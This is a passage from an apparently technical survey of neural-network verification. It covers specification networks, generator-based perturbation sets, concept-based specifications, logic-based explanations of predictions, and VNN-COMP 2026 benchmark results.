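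The rule requires the network f to decelerate wherever g returns "yes", even where g is wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 video frames show a stop sign, and g misses the sign in 2 of them and wrongly detects a sign in 99 (1%) of the other 9,900. If the rule holds, f misses at most 2 signs, but it also brakes in at least 99 frames that show none. The rule sets no upper limit on unnecessary braking, so a network that always returned "decelerate" would satisfy it.

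Making g more cautious reduces these false alarms but usually increases its misses, which weakens the bound. In the extreme case, g misses every sign and the proof is empty, because the inequality only shows that f's miss rate is at most 100%.

### False counterexamples and shared errors

When the solver finds an image for which g returns "yes" and f does not return "decelerate", either network may be wrong. Suppose each image is a single number x from 0 to 10. An image contains a stop sign when x is above 4, f decelerates when x is above 5, and g returns "yes" when x is above 3. Every x above 3 and up to 5 is a counterexample. At x = 4.5 f misses a real sign, but at x = 3.5 there is no sign, so f is right and g is wrong.

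Someone has to look at the image to tell the two cases apart. False counterexamples may be common, because the solver searches every allowed image for a disagreement and g can have adversarial examples of its own. A slightly altered picture of an empty road may make g return "yes". A developer who labeled such pictures as stop signs and added them to f's training data without checking them would train f to repeat g's mistakes.

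Now let g return "yes" only when x is above 6. No x is both above 6 and at most 5, so the solver proves the rule. But f still misses the sign at x = 4.5, and the proof does not reveal this because g misses it too.

How often this happens depends on how similar the networks' errors are. Suppose f and g each miss 200 of 10,000 images of stop signs. If their errors are independent, they share about 4 misses, and the other 196 images that f misses are counterexamples to the rule. If both networks learned from similar photographs, they might share 150 misses, which leaves 50 counterexamples. A developer could correct those 50 and prove the rule, but f would still miss the other 150 images.

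For this reason, Xie and colleagues say it is crucial to train g on a different dataset from f. They also recommend a different architecture and different training settings. These measures make shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out, because some signs, such as those behind branches, are hard for any detector to recognise.

They also suggest that researchers and companies could publish specification networks in shared repositories, and that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks for safety-critical uses. An official network would prevent developers from choosing a g that makes the proof easy, but it would still make mistakes, and every network that passed would have to reproduce its false alarms. The idea is also untested. The conference paper describes the detector in P1 as trained by an authority, but in the experiment the researchers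 trained both networks themselves. The appliedAI Institute, in a summary of Xie and colleagues, considers defining, training and verifying such reference networks a challenge in its own right.

### Later work

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, did not directly support the stop-sign rule. A specification in version 1.0 did not name the network. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, users were expected to supply it in a separate file. To verify a property of several networks, users first merged them into one.

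Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to merging because the merged file differs from the files that run in the deployed system, and because a solver cannot reuse bounds between copies of the same network. The new version allows several networks in one query. Users can also declare two networks identical, or the same in structure but different in weights, so that the solver can apply results about one to the other. The stop-sign rule now needs only a declaration for each network, equations that give both the same pixels, and assertions that g returns "yes" while f ranks some other command above "decelerate".

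Tools have started to support such queries. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, extended its methods to properties that relate several networks. The competition also included 50 tasks on pairs of similar collision-avoidance networks, available only in the new format. In another benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance, so here too a learned model is used to check another network's output. But none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a trained detector to decide when a rule applies, as the stop-sign example does.

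*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) notes that NESAL has no general-purpose reasoning engine and no formal treatment of probability. Even with a new file format, NESAL therefore cannot verify models that use logical rules to combine probabilities, such as a model that derives "stop sign" from the probabilities of "red" and "octagonal".

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Neider co-wrote, suggests using neuro-symbolic verification at the boundaries between components. For example, a property could relate a camera network's outputs to the symbols that a planning program receives. The paper warns against treating those symbols as unquestionable facts. It proposes that a perception component also provide a measure of uncertainty and return "unknown"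 when the conditions for a reliable answer are not met. If the specification network g could give this third answer, a user could find some of the gaps in a proof by counting the images on which g returns "unknown".

A different approach takes the specification from the network under test. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that small regions around reference images are too restrictive to cover unseen test images, and instead defines regions by the network's internal activity. This approach needs no second network, but it loses the independent check that a separately trained g could provide.

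*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to write the specification before the solver starts. A user might require that a classifier still recognise a bird when its beak is hidden. A language model extracts the object and the type of change from that sentence. An object detector then draws a box around the beak in one photograph, and a program writes an ordinary robustness property in which only the pixels inside the box may change. The detector can be large because the solver does not have to encode it, but each result covers only one photograph.

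In tests on photographs of birds, the language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of requests, depending on the model and the instructions. The detector's best single setting located that object in the picture in only 55% of cases. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but someone still has to compare the boxes to choose the right one. If the box is in the wrong place, a correct proof applies to the wrong part of the image. The user therefore has to approve the box first, and the method returns "unknown" if the user rejects it. A user can inspect one box, but not all the images that a specification network accepts.

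## Proofs about realistic image changes and named concepts

A specification network decides which images a rule covers. A learned network called a generator can also produce those images from a few numbers, known as hidden variables. Changing these numbers changes the picture in a structured way, for example by tilting a digit or thickening fog. The verifier checks every picture the generator can produce from a small range of hidden variables.

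### Drawing the perturbation set

Suppose a picture has two pixels, of brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier returns class A if the first pixel is brighter. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.3, the picture can become (0.3, 0.7), which is class B. The class is certain to stay A only if each pixel changes by less than 0.1. But when the light in a room changes, both pixels tend to change together. A generator that adds the same number z to both keeps their difference at 0.2, so the class is A for every z from −0.3 to 0.3.

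Shear, fog and most other realistic changes are harder to write down, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator G on examples of the change. For a clean image x, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

Two other networks, μ and σ, give the mean and standard deviation of the hidden variables for that image. At z = 0 the generator applies the average change, and δ limits how far z may move from 0, in standard deviations.

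The verifier joins G to the classifier f, so that G's output pixels become f's inputs. Robustness then means that f returns the correct label whenever ‖z‖ ≤ δ. Every counterexample is an image that G can generate, rather than an arbitrary combination of pixels, but a proof does not cover images that G cannot generate.

Generators also make the solver's task harder. Their last layer often applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Unlike ReLU, the sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of splits makes it straight. A generator of 28 × 28 digits has 784 sigmoids. Earlier verifiers enclosed each one between straight lines and had no way to improve the enclosure if it proved too loose. Wu and colleagues tighten it in rounds:

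1. The verifier encloses every sigmoid loosely and searches for a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.
2. If the search returns a candidate, the verifier compares it with the true sigmoids. Suppose the candidate has v = 0 and an output of 0.6. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so no real input produces this candidate.
3. The verifier adds an upper limit made of two straight segments that meet at (0, 0.5) and never drop below the curve. This excludes the candidate but no real behaviour, and the search starts again.

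For sheared digits and one pair of networks, this raised the largest δ with a proof from an average of 0.139 to 0.157. The average solving time at that δ rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

### Sheared digits

Wu and colleagues tested classifiers with ordinary training on ten kinds of change. For each kind they took the first 100 test images that the classifier got right and allowed 20 minutes per image. The table gives the number of images with a proof for six of the ten:

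| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Blur | Digits | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | Digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | Digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | Digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog | Small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a proof may have a counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time.

These values of δ are small. A normally distributed variable lies within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean only about 8% of the time, and within 0.5 about 38% of the time. So if the hidden variables follow the normal distribution that the generator assumes, the set at δ = 0.1 contains at most 8% of the shears the generator would draw at random. A given δ also doesn't correspond to a fixed angle of shear, because σ differs between images and between generators.

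Training on digits altered by a learned model of the image change raised both accuracy and the share of images proved robust. On sheared digits from the generator, a classifier trained this way was 96.5% accurate, compared with 71.6% for one with ordinary training. At δ = 0.1, the verifier proved robustness for 86.6% of 500 images with the first classifier and 62.4% with the second. Two other training methods gave nearly equal accuracy on the generated digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% and 73.8% of images respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a perturbation set is a poor guide to robustness over it. Part of the gap in proof rates could also come from the solver timing out more often on some networks.

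All these proofs depend on how well the generator covers real shears. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter for generators of this type. If the training loss is low enough, with high probability every real pair of a clean and a changed image has some z with ‖z‖ ≤ α that generates a picture within distance β of the real one. But if α is larger than δ, the z that matches a real shear may lie outside the set. If β is above zero, the verifier may have checked only a near copy of the real picture, and the classifier could treat the two differently.

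Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. They also show images generated from a grid of latent values, and these images look like the intended changes. Such samples can expose a bad generator, but they cannot prove that it covers every intended change. The researchers therefore want people to check both the generated changes and the counterexamples, since a digit smeared beyond recognition means the generator needs more training data.

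Counterexamples need the same check in the benchmark of generated vehicle images and distance estimates. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools found counterexamples for 12 of the 21 queries in 2026.

The developers of Marabou turned the sheared digits into a competition benchmark of 72 queries. Its joined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the fixed pixels of the clean digit and 8 are hidden variables. In 2026, six tools settled every query, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. For networks of this size, the generator's fit is now a more serious limit than solver speed.

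### Runway images from four numbers

The digit generator's hidden variables have no names. For a camera on an aircraft's wing, some of the generator's inputs can be quantities that an engineer already uses. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built such a generator for a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

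The network under test receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The generator produces the image from the true distance, the true heading error and two hidden variables, which account for whatever else changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The joined network therefore has 4 inputs instead of 128.

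The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell for all permitted values of the hidden variables. They then used these bounds as the basis for a proof about the aircraft's path.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes two simplifications that made the problem this small. The first reduced each camera image from 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to 128 numbers. The second replaced the original generator, which was too complex for the verifier, with a smaller network that imitates it.

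Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how much the smaller generator missed. For each of the 10,000 training images, they used a verification tool to find the closest picture that the generator can draw. Turning one white pixel black would give a distance of 1, although the difference was usually spread over the whole image. One of the two candidate generators had learned to draw only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line, and its distances were clearly larger, so the researchers chose the other. The chosen generator's worst match had the line at the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle, for an aircraft near the limit of the permitted positions and headings.

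The remaining distance matters because the proof covers the generator's close copies of the training images, which are unlikely to match the originals exactly. A proof could cover the training images themselves if it also let the pixels of every generated picture change by up to the measured distance. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave combining generated changes with pixel noise to future work.

Even a perfect score would apply only to the conditions in the training images, which all came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of a single runway. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

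They also had to choose the range of the hidden variables. During training it ran from −1 to 1, but after a first round of verification they found that the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. They cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible pairs of hidden values. A smaller range makes a proof easier but can also exclude real scenes, so they measured the coverage again and found no significant loss.

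Queries about this network, which has only four inputs, have become easy. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN contains 60 queries about whether the network's output stays close to a simple linear formula within a small region. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60.

### Camera moves in a scanned room

MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, uses measured geometry instead of a trained generator. The geometry is a point cloud, a dense set of points that records the surfaces of an indoor scene. A program can use it to compute what a camera would see from any position. The networks classify the resulting colour images, which are 32 × 56 pixels, into 20 kinds of object. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the classification stays correct while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

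The moves are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees in the examples Ladner and colleagues give. Covering a shift of up to one centimetre in either direction would require proofs for 1,000 adjoining intervals of that size. One likely reason the steps are so small is that a pixel at the edge of an object can jump from the object's colour to the background's, which quickly widens the range of possible values.

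The benchmark's format widens the set of allowed images further, because each query gives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the move, and the verifier must allow every combination of values within those ranges. In the two-pixel example, this would turn a harmless change of lighting back into a box that contains (0.3, 0.7). A proof for the box still covers every camera position in the interval, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. Three tools tied for the best result in 2026, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 queries.

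MetaRoom avoids doubts about a learned generator but covers far smaller changes. It also depends on the scan, so moving a chair or changing a lamp would require a new scan.

### Statements about wheels and wings

Generators and point clouds give a verifier more realistic inputs, but the condition on the output still concerns only the final class. A truck classifier could satisfy it by recognising roads. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, propose a language called Con_spec for conditions on what a network recognises along the way. A typical statement is

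predict(truck) implies wheels > wings.

It requires that whenever the network returns "truck", the concept "wheels" be more strongly present than "wings" in the network's internal representation. Users can combine such comparisons and predictions with "and", "or" and "not".

For this comparison, Mangal and colleagues measure how strongly a concept is present in an image using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and was trained so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To represent "metallic", the researchers average CLIP's vectors for dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and this average.

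The network under test has its own internal representation, a list w that its last layer turns into class scores. Mangal and colleagues train a linear map, z = Mw + d, to predict CLIP's list for an image from w. Let a and b be the directions for "wheels" and "wings", scaled to length 1. Then

wheels > wings means (z · a)/‖z‖ > (z · b)/‖z‖.

The length of z cancels, which leaves a linear condition on w. If the network's last layer is linear, the condition that "truck" has the highest score is also linear. The solver looks for a w within given limits for which "truck" scores highest and z · b ≥ z · a. It doesn't have to encode CLIP or the layers that compute w from the pixels, so each query takes at most a few seconds, even for a large network.

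### The study on RIVAL-10

Mangal and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People had labelled every photograph for 18 concepts. The researchers counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant concepts, including wheels, metallic and rectangular. Pairing each of these with each of the twelve irrelevant concepts gave 72 comparisons for trucks, and all ten classes together gave 522.

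The classifier was 96.73% accurate on test images. On the same images, the linear map had a mean squared error of 0.963 and an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations. The map may miss the rest because it translates badly or because the classifier did not keep the information that CLIP has. For example, the classifier labeled one photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP labeled it as a plane. The classifier's representation, translated by the map, also came out as a ship. The researchers treat this as a sign that the two representations do not fully match. But an accurate map should carry over the classifier's mistake, so R² alone cannot show how well the map translates the classifier's representations.

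As a second check, the researchers counted how often each comparison held on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons with the concept "text". The results with the map resembled those for CLIP alone. This supports the readings on ordinary photographs, but a solver also examines lists that no photograph has produced.

For the proofs, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images. They also had to limit w to exclude values that correspond to no meaningful image. They recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers across the images the classifier assigned to a class, then did the same for only the correctly classified images. They also split each class into groups of images that produced similar internal patterns, which gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

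Violations were generally milder in smaller boxes, and different boxes satisfied different comparisons. Only three of these boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied all the comparisons. Each of the three contained a single input, so the proof adds nothing to running the network once. When the researchers tested CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every statement, even within a quarter of a standard deviation of the class average.

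It is unclear how many of these violations are real failures. If two of the 512 numbers always rise and fall together, a box still allows one to be high while the other is low. The counterexample is then a list of numbers that no image produces, so there is no picture to inspect or run through the whole network. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such noise. The attacks by Dankworth and colleagues on rules about concepts at least produce an image.

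A proof over a larger box would rule out a "truck" answer with a stronger reading for wings than for wheels. It would not show that the network answers "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues describe statements of this form as formal explanations that check this. The last layer might still base its score on the road, if roads and wheels usually appear together in the training images.

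Mangal and colleagues suggest, as future work, checking the statements while the system runs, which would avoid the search for suitable boxes. Each new photograph gives one list w, so a program can compute the two strengths and raise an alarm if the network answers "truck" but wings score higher than wheels. A comparison that holds on 96% of real trucks would raise false alarms on the other 4%, and ten such comparisons would flag about a third of all trucks if their failures were independent.

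## Logic-based explanations of why a prediction fails

Comparisons between concepts such as "wheels" and "wings" rely on a learned map from the network's internal values to those concepts. A solver can also work directly on the inputs to determine which ones a prediction depends on. If the prediction is wrong, a developer can see which pixels or measurements were enough to guarantee the wrong answer and which changes to the input would alter it.

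### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define two kinds of explanation for a classifier f and an input v:

- A set of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on those features gets the same class as v. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of this kind, so it stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. (The literature also calls it an abductive explanation.)
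- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can change the class while all other features keep their values from v.

The function f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1, returns 1 at the input (1, 1, 0). Keeping x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees this result whatever x₃ is, and no other minimal set does, so the only sufficient explanation is {x₁, x₂}. Setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to 0 changes the result, so the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}.

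The sufficient explanations are the minimal sets of features that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, changing the features in the contrastive set could change the class while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts its being sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

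An input can have several explanations of each kind. At (1, 1, 1), both {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} are sufficient, and the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. A feature missing from one sufficient explanation may therefore still matter.

### One query per feature

The standard way to find a sufficient explanation is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether any values of the free features change the class.
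3. If the solver finds such values, fix the feature again. If it proves that there are none, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

At (1, 1, 0), the algorithm frees x₁, finds that x₁ = 0 changes the result, and fixes x₁ again. The same happens with x₂. Freeing x₃ doesn't change the result, so only {x₁, x₂} stay fixed. One pass is enough because if freeing a feature lets the class change, it still does when more features are free.

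The order affects the result. At (1, 1, 1), starting with x₁ gives {x₃}, while starting with x₃ gives {x₁, x₂}.

If the solver runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. A false "proved" verdict is more serious, because the algorithm would free a feature that can change the class.

### The link to adversarial examples

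*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a similar duality for a whole model. An explanation here is a minimal combination of feature values that forces a prediction on every input containing it. Other combinations rule the prediction out, and each of them conflicts with every explanation on the value of at least one feature.

One example is a set of rules that predict whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table. The rules always predict "wait" if the restaurant has some customers and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes, and never predict it if the estimate is above 60 minutes. To find the nearest input with a different prediction, a program looks at the combinations of values that rule out the original prediction. It picks the combination closest to the original input and copies all other values from that input.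 For a customer with an estimate of under ten minutes, one candidate changes only the estimate, to more than 60 minutes.

Ignatiev and colleagues call the nearest such input an adversarial example. But a customer who faces an hour's wait may well leave, so the new prediction could be correct. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that searching for an input close to the original that gets a chosen different class can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. The solver cannot determine whether the answer should have changed, so a person has to decide whether the result is a failure.

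The duality also helps find the smallest explanation. Every sufficient explanation must include at least one of the features changed in each adversarial example. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses attacks that change few features, because smaller sets of changed features narrow the search faster.

### Explanations for nearby inputs

The definitions so far let free features take any value, which often makes explanations too large. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features, in which the class is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At (1, 1, 1), the only sufficient explanation contains all three features, because an extreme value of any one of them can change the class. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3 and 4x₁ is 4.

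A distance limit turns each query in the deletion algorithm into a local robustness query in which only some features may change, so any verifier that can fix individual inputs can answer it. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou to explain predictions of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each. Earlier methods, which set no distance limit, had handled networks with about 20. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so each explanation took five queries.

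Images need many more queries. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to handwritten digits and traffic signs, also with Marabou. (Min Wu led this work; Haoze Wu led the work on image generators.) For digits with ε = 0.05, the average explanation kept 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. For traffic signs with ε = 0.005, it kept 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds.

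The explanation of a handwritten "2" included black background pixels as well as the white stroke. The researchers suggest that the prediction depends on some areas being empty, because extra strokes there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

On large networks, many queries time out. The standard algorithm then fixes the undecided pixels, which leaves less room for later searches to find a counterexample. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) put these pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them keep varying. They also start each attack from the input that came closest to succeeding in the previous one, and change only the newly freed pixels.

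For digit images and the largest network, the standard definition took about four hours per image and gave no counterexamples. The new definition took 74 minutes, gave counterexamples for 207 pixels and left another 249 unknown. But such a counterexample may also depend on changing unknown pixels. In a small example with nine features, feature 8 is unnecessary under the standard definition but has a counterexample under the new one, because the unknown feature 7 may also change.

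The table shows average results on digits. The studies used different hardware, networks and values of ε, so the times give only a rough idea of progress.

| Study | ReLU units | ε | Time per image | Pixels kept (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, complete verifier | 20 | 0.05 | 175 seconds | 181 |
| Wu and colleagues, incomplete verifier | 50,960 | 0.03 | 31 minutes | Not reported |
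| De Palma and colleagues | 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| De Palma and colleagues | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457, including 249 unknown |

*FAME* builds explanations from the overestimates that incomplete verifiers compute. It reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than VeriX+, a successor to VeriX. It also reports the first explanations of this type for a ResNet on small colour photographs. Its explanations may be larger than necessary, so it measures how far they could be from minimal.

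### What the guarantee covers

A sufficient explanation proves that the predicted class stays the same if the listed pixels keep their exact values and the others change by at most ε. For the traffic signs, ε = 0.005 is about one brightness step. Wu and colleagues observe that the explanations mostly lie inside the signs and conclude that the network can safely disregard the surroundings. The proofs support this conclusion only for changes that small, so a different background could still change the predicted class.

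The same limit affects their comparison with Anchors, a faster method that looks for image segments that are almost enough to determine the prediction. The researchers overlaid each Anchors explanation on 1,000 other images. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs preserved the prediction every time. They report 100% for VeriX, but this figure applies to changes within ε, which are much smaller than a new background.

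If the network is robust to every change within ε, the sufficient explanation is empty. This happened for a handwritten "0" at ε = 0.01. The user then has to increase ε to learn anything about which pixels matter.

Explanations of the same prediction can also differ greatly. On a small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues compared several orders for freeing pixels. The VeriX order left an average of 737 pixels fixed and their own left 352, though fixing either set guarantees the prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest using an explanation's size as a rough guide to how far to trust it, but a small set need not match what a person would look at.

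An explanation also does not identify a cause in the training data. Suppose a network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, and the sufficient explanation consists of the sticker's pixels. The proof shows that if these pixels stay the same, the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the stated region. It does not show whether the error arose from mislabelled signs in the training set, too few signs with stickers, or something else. To find out, a developer would have to examine the data or retrain the network on a changed set.

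The solver also returns a list of pixels, rather than a reason that a person would accept, such as "the sign is octagonal". Someone has to interpret the pattern, as the researchers did with the black pixels around the "2", and the solver does not check that interpretation.

### Rules about active units

Another way to explain a prediction is to describe what happens inside the network. In the earlier network with y = t − s − 1, where s and t are ReLU units, y is at most −1 whenever t is inactive. The rule "if t is inactive, then y ≤ 0" therefore holds for every input with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, even those far from any training example.

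*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) finds such rules automatically. Its method, which became the tool Prophecy, runs the network on many inputs and records which units in a layer are active for each. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate rule, such as "units 3 and 7 active and unit 12 inactive implies class A", which a solver can check with one query. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method can add conditions to the rule or retrain the tree with the counterexample included. Rules without a proof remain "likely". *Prophecy* (2025) describes a first study of the tool on models that combine images and text.

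*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposed using activation patterns as specifications instead of small regions around reference images. In the later version by Geng and colleagues, a pattern marks each unit as active, inactive or unrestricted. Leaving more units unrestricted covers more inputs but makes the specification harder to prove.

Such a rule is specific to one trained network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. These specifications can apply to other networks, and an expert can judge whether they make sense.

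### Exact analysis of a few inputs

A tool can also keep most inputs fixed and analyse the rest exactly. In *NEUROSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues translate a network into a Java program in which each ReLU is an "if" statement. They use symbolic execution, a software testing technique that runs a program with unknown values and collects the conditions under which it takes each branch. A solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and produce a wrong result.

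In their demonstration, the researchers treated one pixel of a handwritten "8" as unknown. After 54 seconds, the tool found that changing it from 0 to 218 made the network classify the image as a "9". That pixel is a contrastive explanation by itself. A lemma in *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) implies that it must appear in every sufficient explanation of the "8" that lets pixels vary over the same range. The researchers expect that treating all 784 pixels as unknown would take too long.

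SyReNN, a tool by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, divides a line or a flat two-dimensional region of inputs into pieces on which the network is linear. It goes through the layers in order and splits a piece wherever a unit switches between active and inactive. For the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−2, 2], the pieces are [−2, 0] and [0, 2]. Solving y = 0 on each piece gives the exact boundaries of class A, x = −1.5 and x = 1.5.

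For an ACAS Xu network, the researchers varied two of the five inputs and plotted every boundary between advisories. The plot shows a region behind the aircraft where the network can advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. Random tests could miss small regions of this kind. However, the plot is exact only for the chosen values of the other three inputs. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially in the worst case.

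### Comparison with gradient-based attributions

Gradient-based attributions take much less computation than logic-based explanations. They score each feature based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. Integrated Gradients, a common version, averages this response along a straight line from an all-zero input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the feature's value.

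These scores do not guarantee that the high-scoring features fix the prediction. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = 1 + 0.1x₁ − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),

which returns class A if y is positive. At (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.1 and x₂ a score of 0. But if x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ rises to 1, y falls to −0.9 and the class changes. If x₂ stays at 0, y is at least 1 whatever x₁ is. The sufficient explanation is therefore {x₂}, the feature with a score of zero.

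SyReNN can compute Integrated Gradients exactly, because the gradient is constant on each linear piece. But x₂ would still score zero, because Integrated Gradients gives zero to any input that equals its starting value. Every completely black pixel therefore scores zero when the starting image is black, so this method could never highlight the empty areas in the explanation of the "2".

Heuristic scores can still help a solver choose the order in which to free pixels. VeriX measures how much the network's confidence changes when it deletes or inverts each pixel, then starts with the pixels that change it least. On digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order, compared with 294 with a random order, and the solver still checked every pixel it freed.

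## What competitions between verification tools show

Proofs, counterexamples and explanations all depend on how large a network a verifier can handle and how often its verdicts are right. Researchers have compared tools on both points every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 edition.

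### How the competition works

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in a regular track and 6 in an extended track, with 3,618 queries on 553 networks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The time limits within one benchmark were meant to total at most six hours.

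A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 queries the same weight as one of 1,080.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they count a proof as correct if no competitor refutes it with a valid counterexample.

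### How many queries the tools settled

α,β-CROWN won both tracks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and all 245 extended ones. In the regular track, vibecheck settled 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies almost a third of the regular queries, and α,β-CROWN settled all of it. Without safeNLP its share is 91%.

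α,β-CROWN settled every query in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. One of them was ACAS Xu, where the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the other 11 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
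|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | Camera moves in a scanned room | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| ml4acopf | Predicted settings for a power grid | 69 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| SoundnessBench | Hidden counterexamples | 60 | 14 | 45 | 98% |
| cGAN | Generated vehicle images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| YOLO | Object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
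| CORA | Digits, house numbers, photographs | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Certified training | Networks trained for verification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

No tool proved a network robust on any traffic-sign query, so every settled one is a robustness failure. A high share of settled queries therefore does not mean that the networks are robust.

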